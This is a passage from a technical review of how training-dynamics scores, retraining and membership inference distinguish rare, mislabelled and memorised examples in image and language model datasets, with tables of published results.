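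Paul and colleagues also found that the highest-scoring examples can be less useful for training. Using EL2N, they could discard the lower-scoring half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy, and the lowest-scoring quarter of CIFAR-100 while losing at most about 1%. But when they kept only 40% of CIFAR-10, they got the best results by also leaving out the 500 or so highest-scoring images. After they randomised a tenth of the labels, it was best to leave out more of these images. The highest-scoring images therefore include the most useful examples and some of the least useful, and the researchers needed separate validation data to decide how many to leave out.

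Swayamdipta and colleagues ran a similar test on text, training RoBERTa-large, a language classifier with about 355 million parameters, on different thirds of several datasets. In WinoGrande, the model chooses which of two people or things fits a blank in a sentence. In SNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and in QNLI, whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The in-distribution (ID) tests came from the same collections as the training data, and the out-of-distribution (OOD) tests came from separate collections or from questions altered to mislead the model. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

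| Training data | WinoGrande ID | WinoGrande OOD | SNLI ID | SNLI OOD | QNLI ID | QNLI OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7 | 86.0 | 92.0 | 61.8 | 93.7 | 81.7 |
| Random third | 73.3 | 85.6 | 91.3 | 60.4 | 92.7 | 78.3 |
| Easy third | 69.4 | 83.9 | – | – | – | – |
| Hard third | 77.9 | 87.2 | 91.8 | 62.0 | 93.3 | 83.3 |
| Ambiguous third | 78.7 | 87.6 | 92.2 | 63.5 | 93.8 | 83.9 |

The ambiguous third beat the full dataset on every out-of-distribution test, and the easy third did worse than a random third. The size of the advantage is less certain. The out-of-distribution test for WinoGrande has only 424 questions, so the gain of 1.6 points is about seven more correct answers. The SNLI figures are the best of three runs. The QNLI result is more reliable because it is a gain of 2.2 points on 5,324 questions.

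A model trained only on ambiguous examples can fail to learn. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande, or on less, it did no better than chance, even after restarts. Replacing a tenth of that 17% with easy examples fixed the problem. A model may need some easy examples to learn the basic pattern before it can benefit from ambiguous ones.

The benefit of hard examples may depend on the model. Bishnu and Gondoputro (2022), in *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps*, repeated the SNLI experiment with DistilRoBERTa, which has about 82 million parameters. Training on the ambiguous third gave 88.9% accuracy on SNLI's own test set, against 87.9% for a random third and 89.8% for all the data. Training on the hard third gave only 58.6%, compared with 91.8% for RoBERTa-large. The smaller model also failed to fit its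 hard third, reaching 56.8% accuracy on the training examples. Bishnu and Gondoputro suspect that wrong labels are the cause. The gap between the models may also arise because Swayamdipta and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each subset.

Since a steady climb produces high variability, the ambiguous third probably includes many examples that the model learned late but securely. The value of that third would then fit Feldman's argument that rare examples help accuracy. But giving such examples extra weight may not help further. In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, Daga and Ramu (2026) fine-tuned two image classifiers and sampled quickly forgotten images up to 28 times as often as others. None of 48 comparisons with uniform sampling showed a statistically significant difference, although with three runs per method the experiment could detect only differences of about four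 points or more.

### Finding wrong labels

Deliberately corrupted data gives the clearest evidence that these scores respond to errors. When Toneva and colleagues randomly changed the labels of 20% of CIFAR-10, the most forgotten images were mislabelled ones, and the network forgot every mislabelled image at least once. When they instead added heavy noise to the pixels of 20% of the images, the distribution of forgetting events looked much the same. A high forgetting count can therefore mean a wrong label or an unreadable image.

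Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande and trained a simple classifier to find the flipped ones from confidence alone. It made no errors on a balanced test set. With variability alone, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 70%. The test was easy because they chose the examples to flip from the easy-to-learn region, whereas natural errors are often in atypical examples.

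The researchers also tested the classifier on natural errors, and it flagged about 15,000 of SNLI's 549,000 training examples. Two of them relabelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged examples without seeing the original labels. They judged 76% of the flagged examples and 4% of the unflagged ones to be mislabelled or too ambiguous to label. If those shares hold for the whole dataset, the classifier caught about 11,000 problem examples and missed about 21,000, a recall of roughly a third. This estimate is very rough because the 4% represents only about two examples. The 76% also includes ambiguous examples, so it overstates the precision for wrong labels alone.

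Newer work has not settled how precise the method is. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) compares Dataset Cartography with Confident Learning, which looks for label errors using predictions from models that did not train on the example. The paper compares the two methods by how well models perform after filtering, and it lists manual checks of flagged examples and repeat runs as future work. The researchers expect examples that both methods flag to be genuine errors. That may be too optimistic, because a valid rare example can also have low confidence during training and be predicted wrongly by models that never saw it.

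### Repeating the run

A score from one run is useful only if another run would give a similar one. Early results suggested that it would. Toneva and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.89 between the forgetting counts of any two CIFAR-10 runs, and 0.98 between the totals of two groups of five runs. Swayamdipta and colleagues found average correlations of at least 0.75 across five seeds for confidence and variability on WinoGrande.

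Even with correlations this high, the examples a detector would flag can differ greatly between runs. If the scores from two runs followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, only about 54% of the examples in the top 1% in one run would also be in the top 1% in the other. With a correlation of 0.5, the overlap would be about 13%. These figures are illustrative, since real scores are not normally distributed.

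In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) measured how much such scores vary between runs by training ResNet-20, a network of about 0.27 million parameters, 40 times on CIFAR-10. They computed eight scores for each image, including mean loss, forgetting events, EL2N, GraNd and the variance of gradients, and found that the scores of difficult images generally varied most. Even after averaging over five runs, the median image's rank differed by 1,500 to 5,000 places, or 3 to 10% of the dataset, between one set of runs and another. When they split the dataset in half by score, 5 to 20% of the images changed halves.

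A score can work well for pruning and still be unreliable for judging single examples. If a developer discards the easier half of a dataset, it makes little difference if images near the middle of the ranking change places, but checking whether a particular image is mislabelled depends on that image's own score.

Combining scores does not solve the problem. Kwok and colleagues found that a single factor, which they interpret as general difficulty, accounted for about 85% of the variation among the averaged scores. Ranking images by that factor was about as unstable as ranking them by a typical single score. If most scores measure the same kind of difficulty, their agreement is weak evidence that an example is mislabelled rather than rare. Kwok and colleagues did not include variability as Dataset Cartography defines it, and they leave open whether it measures something different.

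Fine-tuning seems to give less stable results. Daga and Ramu fine-tuned ResNet-18 and DeiT-Small, a transformer of about 22 million parameters, on retinal scans and photographs of birds, and recorded after every epoch whether the model classified each training image correctly. For each image they fitted a forgetting rate λ, assuming that the chance of a correct prediction t epochs after the model first learned the image is e^(−λt). Across ten seeds, the rank correlation between the rates from two runs was 0.37 to 0.59. The correlation for forgetting counts was 0.89, although the two studies used different scores and different kinds of correlation.

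Some of the instability may come from λ itself. The formula describes an image that the model learns and then gradually loses, but only 0.1 to 0.8% of images followed that pattern. The models usually forgot and relearned images repeatedly, or never forgot them. The loss after five epochs of training only the final layer did correlate with the forgetting rate in a different run, at 0.29 to 0.43.

Scores also depend on the architecture. On the retinal scans, Daga and Ramu found correlations of 0.45 and 0.59 between runs of the same model but only 0.30 between the two models. In the experiments by Kwok and colleagues, many images had significantly different scores under ResNet than under VGG, another family of image classifiers. Scores for eight well-chosen images were usually enough to identify which architecture had produced them. Paul and colleagues, however, found that EL2N scores from one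 architecture selected equally good training sets for another. Both findings can be true, since selecting a large training set requires only a rough ranking.

The dataset also affects how closely scores from different models agree. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, measured difficulty by how much more probability a fine-tuned language model assigns to the correct label with the input than without it. Scores from different models correlated above 0.80 on SNLI but only 0.40 to 0.65 on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical.

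With generative models, the measurement itself can add noise. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examines difficulty labels in a form of reinforcement learning where a language model practises on problems with checkable answers. It measures agreement between two evaluations as the number of problems that both put in a group, divided by the number that at least one did. With 32 sampled responses, agreement was 0.751 between separately trained models and only 0.798 between two evaluations of the same checkpoint, so random sampling alone could produce about 81% of the apparent disagreement between training runs. A diffusion model's loss is also noisy in this way, but a language model's loss on a fixed text is not, because scoring the same text twice at the same checkpoint gives almost exactly the same number.

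### Applying the scores to generated text

All these scores need a recorded answer. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026) extends data maps to tasks in which each word has its own label, by averaging the probabilities of the correct labels over the words. The same average would work for the next tokens of a language model, but a single strange token changes it little. In the earlier "left the fjord" example, lowering the probability of "fjord" from 0.01 to 0.0001 would reduce the average probability only from 0.44 to 0.43, but would raise the per-example loss from 1.84 to 3.38.

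Lago and colleagues use data maps to study text written by language models. They had six open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters write labelled examples for tasks such as sentiment classification and grammatical analysis. They then trained RoBERTa and other models on these examples and compared the resulting maps with those for human-written examples. The training dynamics are those of the model that learns from the text, not the one that wrote it. A developer could study a deployed model's outputs in the same way, by collecting a large batch and training a second model on it. This would work only after the outputs had been collected, and each output would need a label or other target.

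*Data Quality Control in Federated Instruction-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) applies data maps to text-generating models fine-tuned on instructions and responses. Examples with low confidence and low variability tended to score low on the paper's own measure of data quality. This agrees with the findings for classifiers, but the paper compares one automatic score with another and does not show how many of the low-scoring examples were rare but valid.

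Paul and colleagues found no visible correlation between EL2N scores and memorisation scores for 1,015 images from CIFAR-100, about 2% of its training set, so an example that is hard early in training is not necessarily one that the model has to memorise. They also tested three variants of their scores that ignored the label, including one that measured only how far the model's probabilities were from uniform. None chose significantly better training images than random selection did. Similar scores may therefore work poorly on a deployed model's outputs, which come with no recorded answer.

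## Retraining with and without an example

A training log records how a model came to fit an example, but not what the model would have predicted if it had never trained on that example. Suppose the losses on two photographs fall slowly to zero along the same path. The model may have learned the first from similar photographs that were also slow to learn, and the second only from the photograph itself. Retraining without each photograph would distinguish the two cases, because the loss would end up low only on the first. Researchers therefore use retraining as the reference standard for memorisation and judge signals that need less compute by how closely they match it.

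### One set of models for every example

Computing the memorisation score exactly requires training a separate set of models for every example. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang estimate that this takes roughly n/σ² training runs for n examples and a standard error of σ, or five million runs for 50,000 images and a standard error of 0.1.

They avoided this by training each model on a random 70% of the data. About 70% of the models are then trained on any given image and the rest are not, so the same models can be used to score every image. An image's score is the difference between the two groups' accuracy on that image. They trained 4,000 models each for MNIST and CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet. With 4,000 models, about 2,800 are trained on a given image and 1,200 are not, so the standard error of its score is 0.017 or less.

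Leaving out 30% of the data at once, rather than a single example, slightly changes what the score measures. Take an image with one near-duplicate, and suppose that a model classifies both correctly if it has trained on either. Removing only that image makes no difference, so its exact score is 0. But when models train on random subsets, about 30% of those that lack the image also lack its near-duplicate, so its estimated score is about 0.3. With two near-duplicates, it would be about 0.09.

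Feldman and Zhang used ResNet50, a classifier with about 25 million parameters, for ImageNet and CIFAR-100. About 32% of ImageNet images scored at least 0.3, and 18,099 of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 images scored above 0.25. Memorisation played a much smaller role on MNIST, where the digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples. Given the arithmetic above, some of the 32% of ImageNet images may have one close lookalike rather than none.

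### What the memorised images contribute

Removing the most memorised 32% of ImageNet lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing a random 32% lowered it by about 2.6. Memorised images therefore contribute more to test accuracy than randomly chosen ones, as the long-tail theory predicts, but the difference of about 0.8 points is modest.

Individual pairs of training and test images provide better evidence. The influence of a training image on a test image is the difference in accuracy on the test image between models trained with and without the training image. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

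| Dataset | Pairs | Test images involved | Share of test set | Test images with only one such training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Most of the affected test images depended on a single training image, which fits Feldman's account of singletons. The researchers then removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 2% of the training set, and retrained 100 times. Average test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 affected test images it fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which explains nearly all of the overall drop.

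Part of this benefit is an artefact of how the datasets were assembled. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session, and CIFAR-100 has many such pairs. Memorising a photograph helps less when the test set doesn't contain another shot of the same scene. But more than 80% of the pairs had an influence below 0.4, and these mostly showed similar subjects in separate photographs.

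The result also holds for some language tasks. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* found that removing the most memorised examples lowered accuracy more than removing random ones.

Even this reference standard does not separate rare examples from mislabelled ones. Images with scores near 1 were a mixture of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled images. Influence can help, because a correctly labelled photograph of a rare heron should improve predictions on other photographs of that heron, while a mislabelled one should not. However, a correctly labelled image will also show no influence if the test set contains nothing like it.

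Feldman and Zhang tried a shortcut that was 720 times faster. They trained ResNet50 once on all of CIFAR-100, kept its internal features fixed, and retrained only the last layer on the random subsets. Only 38 images then scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 under full retraining. Every image, including those missing from a subset, had already shaped the features, so the last layer could classify the missing images anyway. A valid comparison has to leave the example out from the start of training.

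Exact scores still take too much computation for most researchers. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), a study of image classifiers in scientific fields, measures memorisation only for the hardest 5% of training examples and treats the rest as not memorised. This saves a lot of computation but assumes that difficulty and memorisation are correlated.

### The spread of an example's losses

Membership inference, which means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data, provides a second measure. In the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), one of the strongest methods, the attacker trains many shadow models of the same design as the target, about half of them with the example and half without, and checks which group the target's behaviour on the example resembles more. If every model has a low loss on an ordinary frog photograph, the attacker can't tell from the loss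 whether the target trained on it. Membership is easy to detect for a strange frog photograph if the loss is near 0.1 for models that trained on it and near 2.5 for the others.

LiRA needs up to hundreds of extra models. Pollock, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*, tried to predict its results from the log of a single run. They trained WideResNet28-2, a classifier with about 1.5 million parameters, on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images for 100 epochs and recorded the loss on each image after every epoch. Their score, the loss-trace interquartile range (LT-IQR), is the spread of the middle half of those losses. Three invented images show how it behaves:

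| Image | Loss at epochs 1–9 | Middle half | LT-IQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 2.3, 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Learned late | 2.5, 2.4, 2.2, 2.0, 1.5, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2 to 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Never learned | 2.6, 2.5, 2.5, 2.4, 2.4, 2.4, 2.3, 2.3, 2.2 | 2.3 to 2.5 | 0.2 |

The final loss is almost the same for the first two images, although the model probably memorised only the second. LT-IQR separates them. It is also low for the third image, which the model barely learned.

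LiRA, with 256 shadow models, correctly identified 2,435 of the 25,000 training images as members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Pollock and colleagues call these images vulnerable. Of the 250 images (1%) with the highest LT-IQR, 92% were vulnerable. Those roughly 230 images were 9.4% of all the vulnerable ones, and the most that any selection of 250 could include was 10.3%. Among the top 2,500 images, precision was 60% and recall 61%. Ranking by final loss gave a precision of 21% in the top 1%, about twice the 9.7% expected from random choice.

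The exact formula mattered less than using the whole trajectory. The mean loss over all epochs reached 91% precision, while the largest single loss reached 42%. Recording the losses added no significant time when the researchers reused the losses from training, and about 20% more time when they computed new ones.

Precision in the top 1% was 97% on CIFAR-100, where 24% of the images were vulnerable, and 79% for a smaller network on CIFAR-10, where only 5% were. Across the full CIFAR-10 ranking, LT-IQR and LiRA had a rank correlation of 0.62, so LT-IQR works better for finding the most exposed images than for ordering the rest. Pollock and colleagues note that they have no principled way to set a threshold, so a developer has to decide how far down the ranking to look.

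The top of the ranking was fairly stable. When the researchers repeated the attack on up to ten models trained from different random seeds, 96% of the top 250 images were vulnerable in at least half of the models, and 77% in all of them.

### Cumulative loss

Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, add up an example's losses over training and call the total cumulative sample loss (CSL). If every example has the same number of readings, the total gives the same ranking as the mean. They also derive a bound on the average memorisation score of a group of examples:

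$$\mathbb{E}[\text{mem}]\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{CSL}]+\beta-\xi}{L}$$

Here L is the largest possible loss, β limits how much the loss can change when one example is left out, and ξ is an offset that puts CSL on the right scale. Under this bound, a group with a low cumulative loss cannot be heavily memorised on average, but a high cumulative loss does not prove memorisation, because the model may never have learned the examples.

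To test the measure, they compared it and several alternatives with Feldman and Zhang's published scores. The table gives Pearson correlations for an Inception network on CIFAR-100 and ResNet50 on ImageNet.

| Signal | CIFAR-100, all | CIFAR-100, 5,000 most memorised | ImageNet, all | ImageNet, 50,000 most memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative loss | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Loss sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
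| Forgetting frequency | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Curvature | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Final loss | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

Loss sensitivity measures how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the input, and curvature measures how sharply the loss bends near that input. Cumulative loss had the highest correlation with memorisation in every column. Forgetting frequency correlated reasonably well with memorisation on CIFAR-100 but hardly at all on ImageNet, so a signal that works on one dataset may fail on another.

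Among the most memorised images, even cumulative loss correlated only weakly with the scores, at 0.21, which explains about 4% of their variation. Some weakening is inevitable because these images all have high scores, which vary less. The result still means that cumulative loss is better at finding the memorised group than at ranking the images within it.

Ravikumar and colleagues put more weight on cosine similarity, which was 0.94 for the same 50,000 images. Cosine similarity does not subtract each list's average, so any two lists of high scores will look alike. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.0, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.9, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 and a correlation of −0.5.

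When the researchers randomly mislabelled 1 to 10% of the images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, cumulative loss detected them with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. This measures how well it separated wrong labels from all correct ones, most of which belong to typical images. In the unaltered CIFAR-100, the highest-scoring images included copies of the same picture with conflicting labels, such as "crab" and "spider". Garg, Ravikumar and Roy had used curvature to find duplicates of this kind in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023), and their highest-scoring images were also a mixture of rare, mislabelled and conflicting ones.

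Researchers are still looking for substitutes for retraining that need less computation. *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* adds up the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which can be computed during training with little extra computation. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses cumulative loss in place of the memorisation score.

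### Counterfactual memorisation in text

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied the subset method to language models in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. They measured the share of a document's tokens that the model predicted correctly from the preceding text, instead of whether it predicted a correct label. For example, a document's counterfactual memorisation is 0.35 if models trained on it predict 60% of its tokens correctly and models not trained on it predict 25%.

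For each of three collections of English text, they trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. The rankings from separate groups of models began to agree closely at about 96 models per group. Training ran for 60 epochs, although the models started to overfit around the fifth. Large language models see most of their data about once, so these experiments probably overstate how much such models memorise.

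Unconventional text scored highest. A press release in capital letters scored 0.65, and tables, lists and documents in several languages also scored high. News reports of specific events came next. Formulaic articles about stock options scored about 0.04, because the training data still contained many others like them.

Memorisation scores peaked at intermediate difficulty and were low for the hardest documents, because even the models trained on those documents could not predict them well. Image classifiers, by contrast, fit nearly every training image, so the hardest images tend to have the highest memorisation scores. A language model can fail to learn a garbled document at all, in which case cumulative loss would rank the document near the top even though the model had memorised little of it, whereas LT-IQR might correctly rank it low.

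Duplication lowered the score, with a correlation of −0.39 between the score and the number of near-duplicates among about 38,000 news documents that had any. The small training subsets may have weakened this relationship. If a document has only one near-duplicate, a model trained without the document also lacks the near-duplicate three times out of four, so the document can still score high. With ten near-duplicates, all of them are missing only about 6% of the time.

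The same models can be used to measure a training document's influence on text that none of them were trained on. For held-out news articles, the strongest influences came from nearly identical training articles, followed by other reports of the same event. Influence tended to fall again when the training document's memorisation score was above 0.4. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many of those documents are low-quality text from which a model learns nothing useful for other documents.

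They also measured influence on 24,576 texts written by Grover-Mega, a news generator with 1.5 billion parameters. A generated text has no memorisation score, but training documents can still measurably influence it. The largest influences were about half the size of those on real articles. The retrained models were trained on only part of the generator's training data, so the measurements could have missed some sources of the generated texts. A high influence score can show that an output depends on one particular document, which may explain why the output is odd. It doesn't show that the output is anomalous, and a new output that depends on no single document would score near zero.

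Retraining hundreds of models is more realistic for fine-tuning than for a full training run, but it still takes a lot of computation. *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification* (2024) puts the computation for 100 shadow models at 100 epochs, and proposes a method that uses about two-thirds of an epoch to predict memorisation from an early stage of a single run.

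### Membership inference on larger language models

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran LiRA on a much larger scale. They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 50 million web texts each. Most attacks used 128 reference models, which play the same role as shadow models.

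After one pass over a dataset of the recommended size for each model, the attack's AUROC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the one with about a billion, though it did not fall steadily with size. Training on the same data more than once made membership easier to detect. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUROC of 0.620 after one pass over its full dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it, which is the same total amount of training. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUROC rose from 0.573 after the first epoch to 0.797 after the tenth.

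These results limit what to expect from log-based scores. LT-IQR approximates LiRA on image classifiers trained for 100 epochs. But when a model trains on text in a single pass, LiRA itself is weak, and LT-IQR cannot measure the spread of a sequence's losses if the log records only one.

In the model with 140 million parameters, examples seen late in training were also generally easier to identify as members than those seen early, which the model had had more time to forget. The most vulnerable texts also tended to be longer, which complicated this pattern. For many texts the attack's accuracy was close to chance, and the result could change with the random seed that set the order of the data, so a single attack is poor evidence that the model memorised a particular text.

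Retraining also averages over differences in timing, because its many runs use different data orders, but a developer usually wants to know about one finished model. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* distinguishes memorisation by a training procedure from memorisation in a particular run, and estimates the second from saved checkpoints. The method takes sequences the model trained on between two checkpoints and compares their change in loss with that of sequences it never trained on. Suppose the mean loss on the first group falls from 2.90 to 2.80 over that interval, while the mean loss on the second falls from 2.91 to 2.84. General improvement accounts for a drop of 0.07, and the remaining 0.03 is the estimated effect of training on the first group.

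This calculation needs no retraining, but it assumes that the two losses would have fallen equally if the model had trained on neither group. It also averages over the whole group, so it cannot identify the one sequence in a thousand that the model memorised.

### When two measures disagree

*Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes the relationship between counterfactual memorisation and other kinds as unexplored. Hayes and colleagues have since compared membership inference with text extraction, which tests whether a model can reproduce its training text. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA most strongly identified as part of the 140-million-parameter model's training data, 713 were members. The researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even the member that was easiest to extract would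 take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. They found no correlation between the membership inference and extraction measures.

The two measures can disagree without either being wrong, because the memorisation score depends on how much better a model predicts a text after training on it, while extraction depends only on how well the finished model predicts it. Suppose a model predicts 99% of the tokens in a common software licence whether or not one particular copy was in its training data. That copy has a memorisation score of 0, but if errors are independent, the model has a 60% chance of getting 50 tokens in a row right. For the minutes of an obscure committee, training on them might raise accuracy from 20% to 60%. The score is a high 0.4, but the chance of 50 correct tokens in a row is less than one in a hundred billion.

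Becker and colleagues question whether the memorisation score measures memorisation. A classifier labels nearly every training image correctly, so an image's score mostly reflects how accurately the classifier labels that image when trained without it. They argue that this accuracy measures generalisation, or how well the rest of the data predicts the image's label. Their random-label test avoids this problem, but it cannot show whether memorising an image's real label improves the model's predictions.

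The right measure depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to remove a document needs to know how the model would behave without it, and retraining measures this directly. Someone worried about copied text should test what the model generates, and an auditor checking whether a company trained a model on certain records needs membership inference. A log-based score that predicts one of these outcomes needs separate testing before anyone uses it to predict another. For example, LT-IQR's 92% precision is not evidence that it can find text that a language model will reproduce.

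Disagreement can also help to sort examples. If a model can reproduce a text that has a low memorisation score, the training data probably contains other copies. If the loss on a text stays high and its memorisation score is low, the model probably never learned it, perhaps because the text is garbled. An example with a high memorisation score and no influence on anything else could be an error or a valid case with no counterpart in the test data, so a person would have to check it.

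## Planted examples: telling rare from mislabelled and from poisoned

Checking examples by hand is slow, so researchers often plant unusual ones instead. They flip some labels, add noise to some images or keep only a few members of a class. Then they train a model and test whether a detector can identify the planted examples from the training record. Because they know which examples they planted, they can count how many the detector finds and how many normal examples it wrongly flags.

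Planted anomalies may be easier to find than natural ones. A program that flips labels at random is as likely to change "ferry" to "broccoli" as to "barge", whereas people mostly confuse things that look alike.

### Matching loss curves to known examples

Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues (2022), in *Metadata Archaeology*, used planted examples as a reference collection. They made six groups of images, which they call probes:

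| Probe | Contents |
|---|---|
| Typical | Images that models usually classify correctly without having trained on them |
| Atypical | Images that models usually get wrong without having trained on them |
| Randomly labelled | Ordinary images with random labels |
| Corrupted | Ordinary images with added noise, mostly still recognisable |
| Random input | Pure noise with random labels |
| Out-of-distribution | Images from outside the dataset |

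The typical and atypical groups come from scores that other researchers had computed by testing models on images left out of their training sets. A developer with a new dataset would have to compute such scores first.

Siddiqui and colleagues added 250 images of each kind to the training set, trained a classifier as usual and recorded the loss on every image after each epoch. To classify an unknown image, they measured the Euclidean distance between its loss curve and the curve of every probe image:

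$$d(s,g)=\sqrt{\sum_{e=1}^{E}(s_e-g_e)^2}$$

Here s_e and g_e are the losses of the unknown image and the probe image at epoch e. Confidence and variability ignore the order of the epochs, but this distance compares losses epoch by epoch, so two images whose losses fall at different times are far apart. They then took the 20 nearest probe images. If 13 of these are randomly labelled, 5 are atypical and 2 are typical, the unknown image has an estimated 65% chance of being mislabelled.

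They tested the method on another 250 images of each kind, using ResNet-50 on ImageNet. It identified the right group 81.9% of the time among the four groups with the most distinct curves (guessing would give 25%), and about 78% of the time among all six (guessing would give 17%). The four-group test left out the out-of-distribution images and a "random output" group, apparently the randomly labelled images. The curves of these two groups overlapped, perhaps because an out-of-distribution image also has a label that doesn't fit it. So the 81.9% does not seem to cover wrong labels, the errors developers most often look for.

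The test groups were also the same size. Wrong labels are rarer in a real dataset, so precision would be lower. If 1% of labels are wrong, a detector that recognises 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other images has a precision of 14%.

The method can still be useful when nobody has to judge single images. Siddiqui and colleagues trained a classifier on a blend of each image's recorded label and the model's own prediction, giving the label less weight when the image's loss curve resembled those of mislabelled images. With extreme label noise, the classifier reached about 59% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 47% for a method designed for noisy labels. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 16.5% and 6.5%. In a test on clothing photographs from the web, they trained on images that the model had not yet learned but whose curves resembled those of clean data. Training was about ten times faster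 than with random selection. Choosing the images with the highest loss gave poor results because many were mislabelled.

All of these experiments used image classifiers. In most of them, the researchers included the probes in the training data, because leaving the probes out can shift their loss curves. The loss curve of an input that the model never trained on therefore can't be compared directly with the curves of these probes.

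### Setting a threshold with planted errors

Developers can also use planted errors to decide which scores are suspicious. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* describes adding an extra class to the training set, filling it with deliberately mislabelled examples, and using their scores to set the threshold for flagging the rest. On WebVision50, a collection of web images, the method removed 17% of the training data. *Learning from Training Dynamics* describes training a small neural network on artificial errors, so that it learns to recognise wrong labels from the raw training record. Developers can then apply the network to other datasets.

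Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Discriminative Dynamics with Label Corruption for Noisy Label Detection*, plant errors in a dataset that already contains an unknown number of its own. They copy some images, alter the copies slightly, for example by mirroring them, and replace each copy's label with a random different one. A few of the new labels will be correct by accident, because the original label was wrong and the random one happens to be right. If a share η of the original labels is wrong and there are C classes, the share of wrong labels among the copies is

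$$1-\frac{\eta}{C-1}$$

With ten classes and 20% wrong labels, about 97.8% of the copies are mislabelled, so they are a reliable sample of wrong labels even though nobody has cleaned the original data.

Kim and colleagues assume that random errors are easier to spot than most natural ones. They record whether the classifier's prediction matches the given label at each epoch, then train a second network to sort these records into a clean and a noisy cluster. Part of the second network's training objective pulls suspected natural errors towards the planted random ones. This may help with natural errors that behave like weaker versions of random ones. It is less likely to help when annotators consistently make the same mistake, because the classifier can learn that mistake as an ordinary pattern.

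### Timing what a model forgets

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, wanted to separate rare examples from mislabelled ones, which a model may learn equally late. They split the training set at random into two equal halves. First they trained a classifier on one half until it fitted every example, and then they continued training the same classifier on the other half only. For each example in the first half they recorded two times:

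- **First-split learning time** is the epoch in the first stage after which the model always classifies the example correctly.
- **Second-split forgetting time** is the epoch in the second stage after which the model never classifies it correctly again.

"Correctly" here means according to the recorded label, even if that label is wrong.

The earlier example with 1,000 common gradients helps explain why the second stage separates mislabelled images from rare ones. During the first stage, training on a mislabelled image eventually forces the model to fit the wrong label. During the second stage, the model no longer trains on that image, but new images of the same kind keep pushing it towards the right label, and it soon forgets the wrong one. The same training barely changes the loss on an isolated rare image.

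Maini and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear model. After the right amount of second-stage training, the model has very probably forgotten a mislabelled example but still classifies a rare one correctly. If training continues indefinitely, it forgets the rare example too, because the second half contains no others from its group. It does not forget "complex" examples, which come from groups that are harder to learn but still have members in the second half. The proof assumes that the mislabelled example comes from a common group and that the second half contains no wrong labels.

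In their main experiments, they trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on several datasets after randomly changing 10% of the labels. The table gives the AUROC for separating mislabelled images from all correctly labelled ones.

| Signal | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST | EMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning time | 0.834 | 0.740 | 0.700 | 0.973 | 0.987 |
| Number of epochs correct, first stage | 0.912 | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.998 | 0.990 |
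| Total confidence, first stage | 0.786 | 0.947 | 0.860 | 0.965 | 0.984 |
| Forgetting events | 0.781 | 0.580 | 0.300 | 0.377 | 0.386 |
| Second-split forgetting time | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.865 | 0.997 | 0.987 |
| Learning and forgetting times combined | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.926 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

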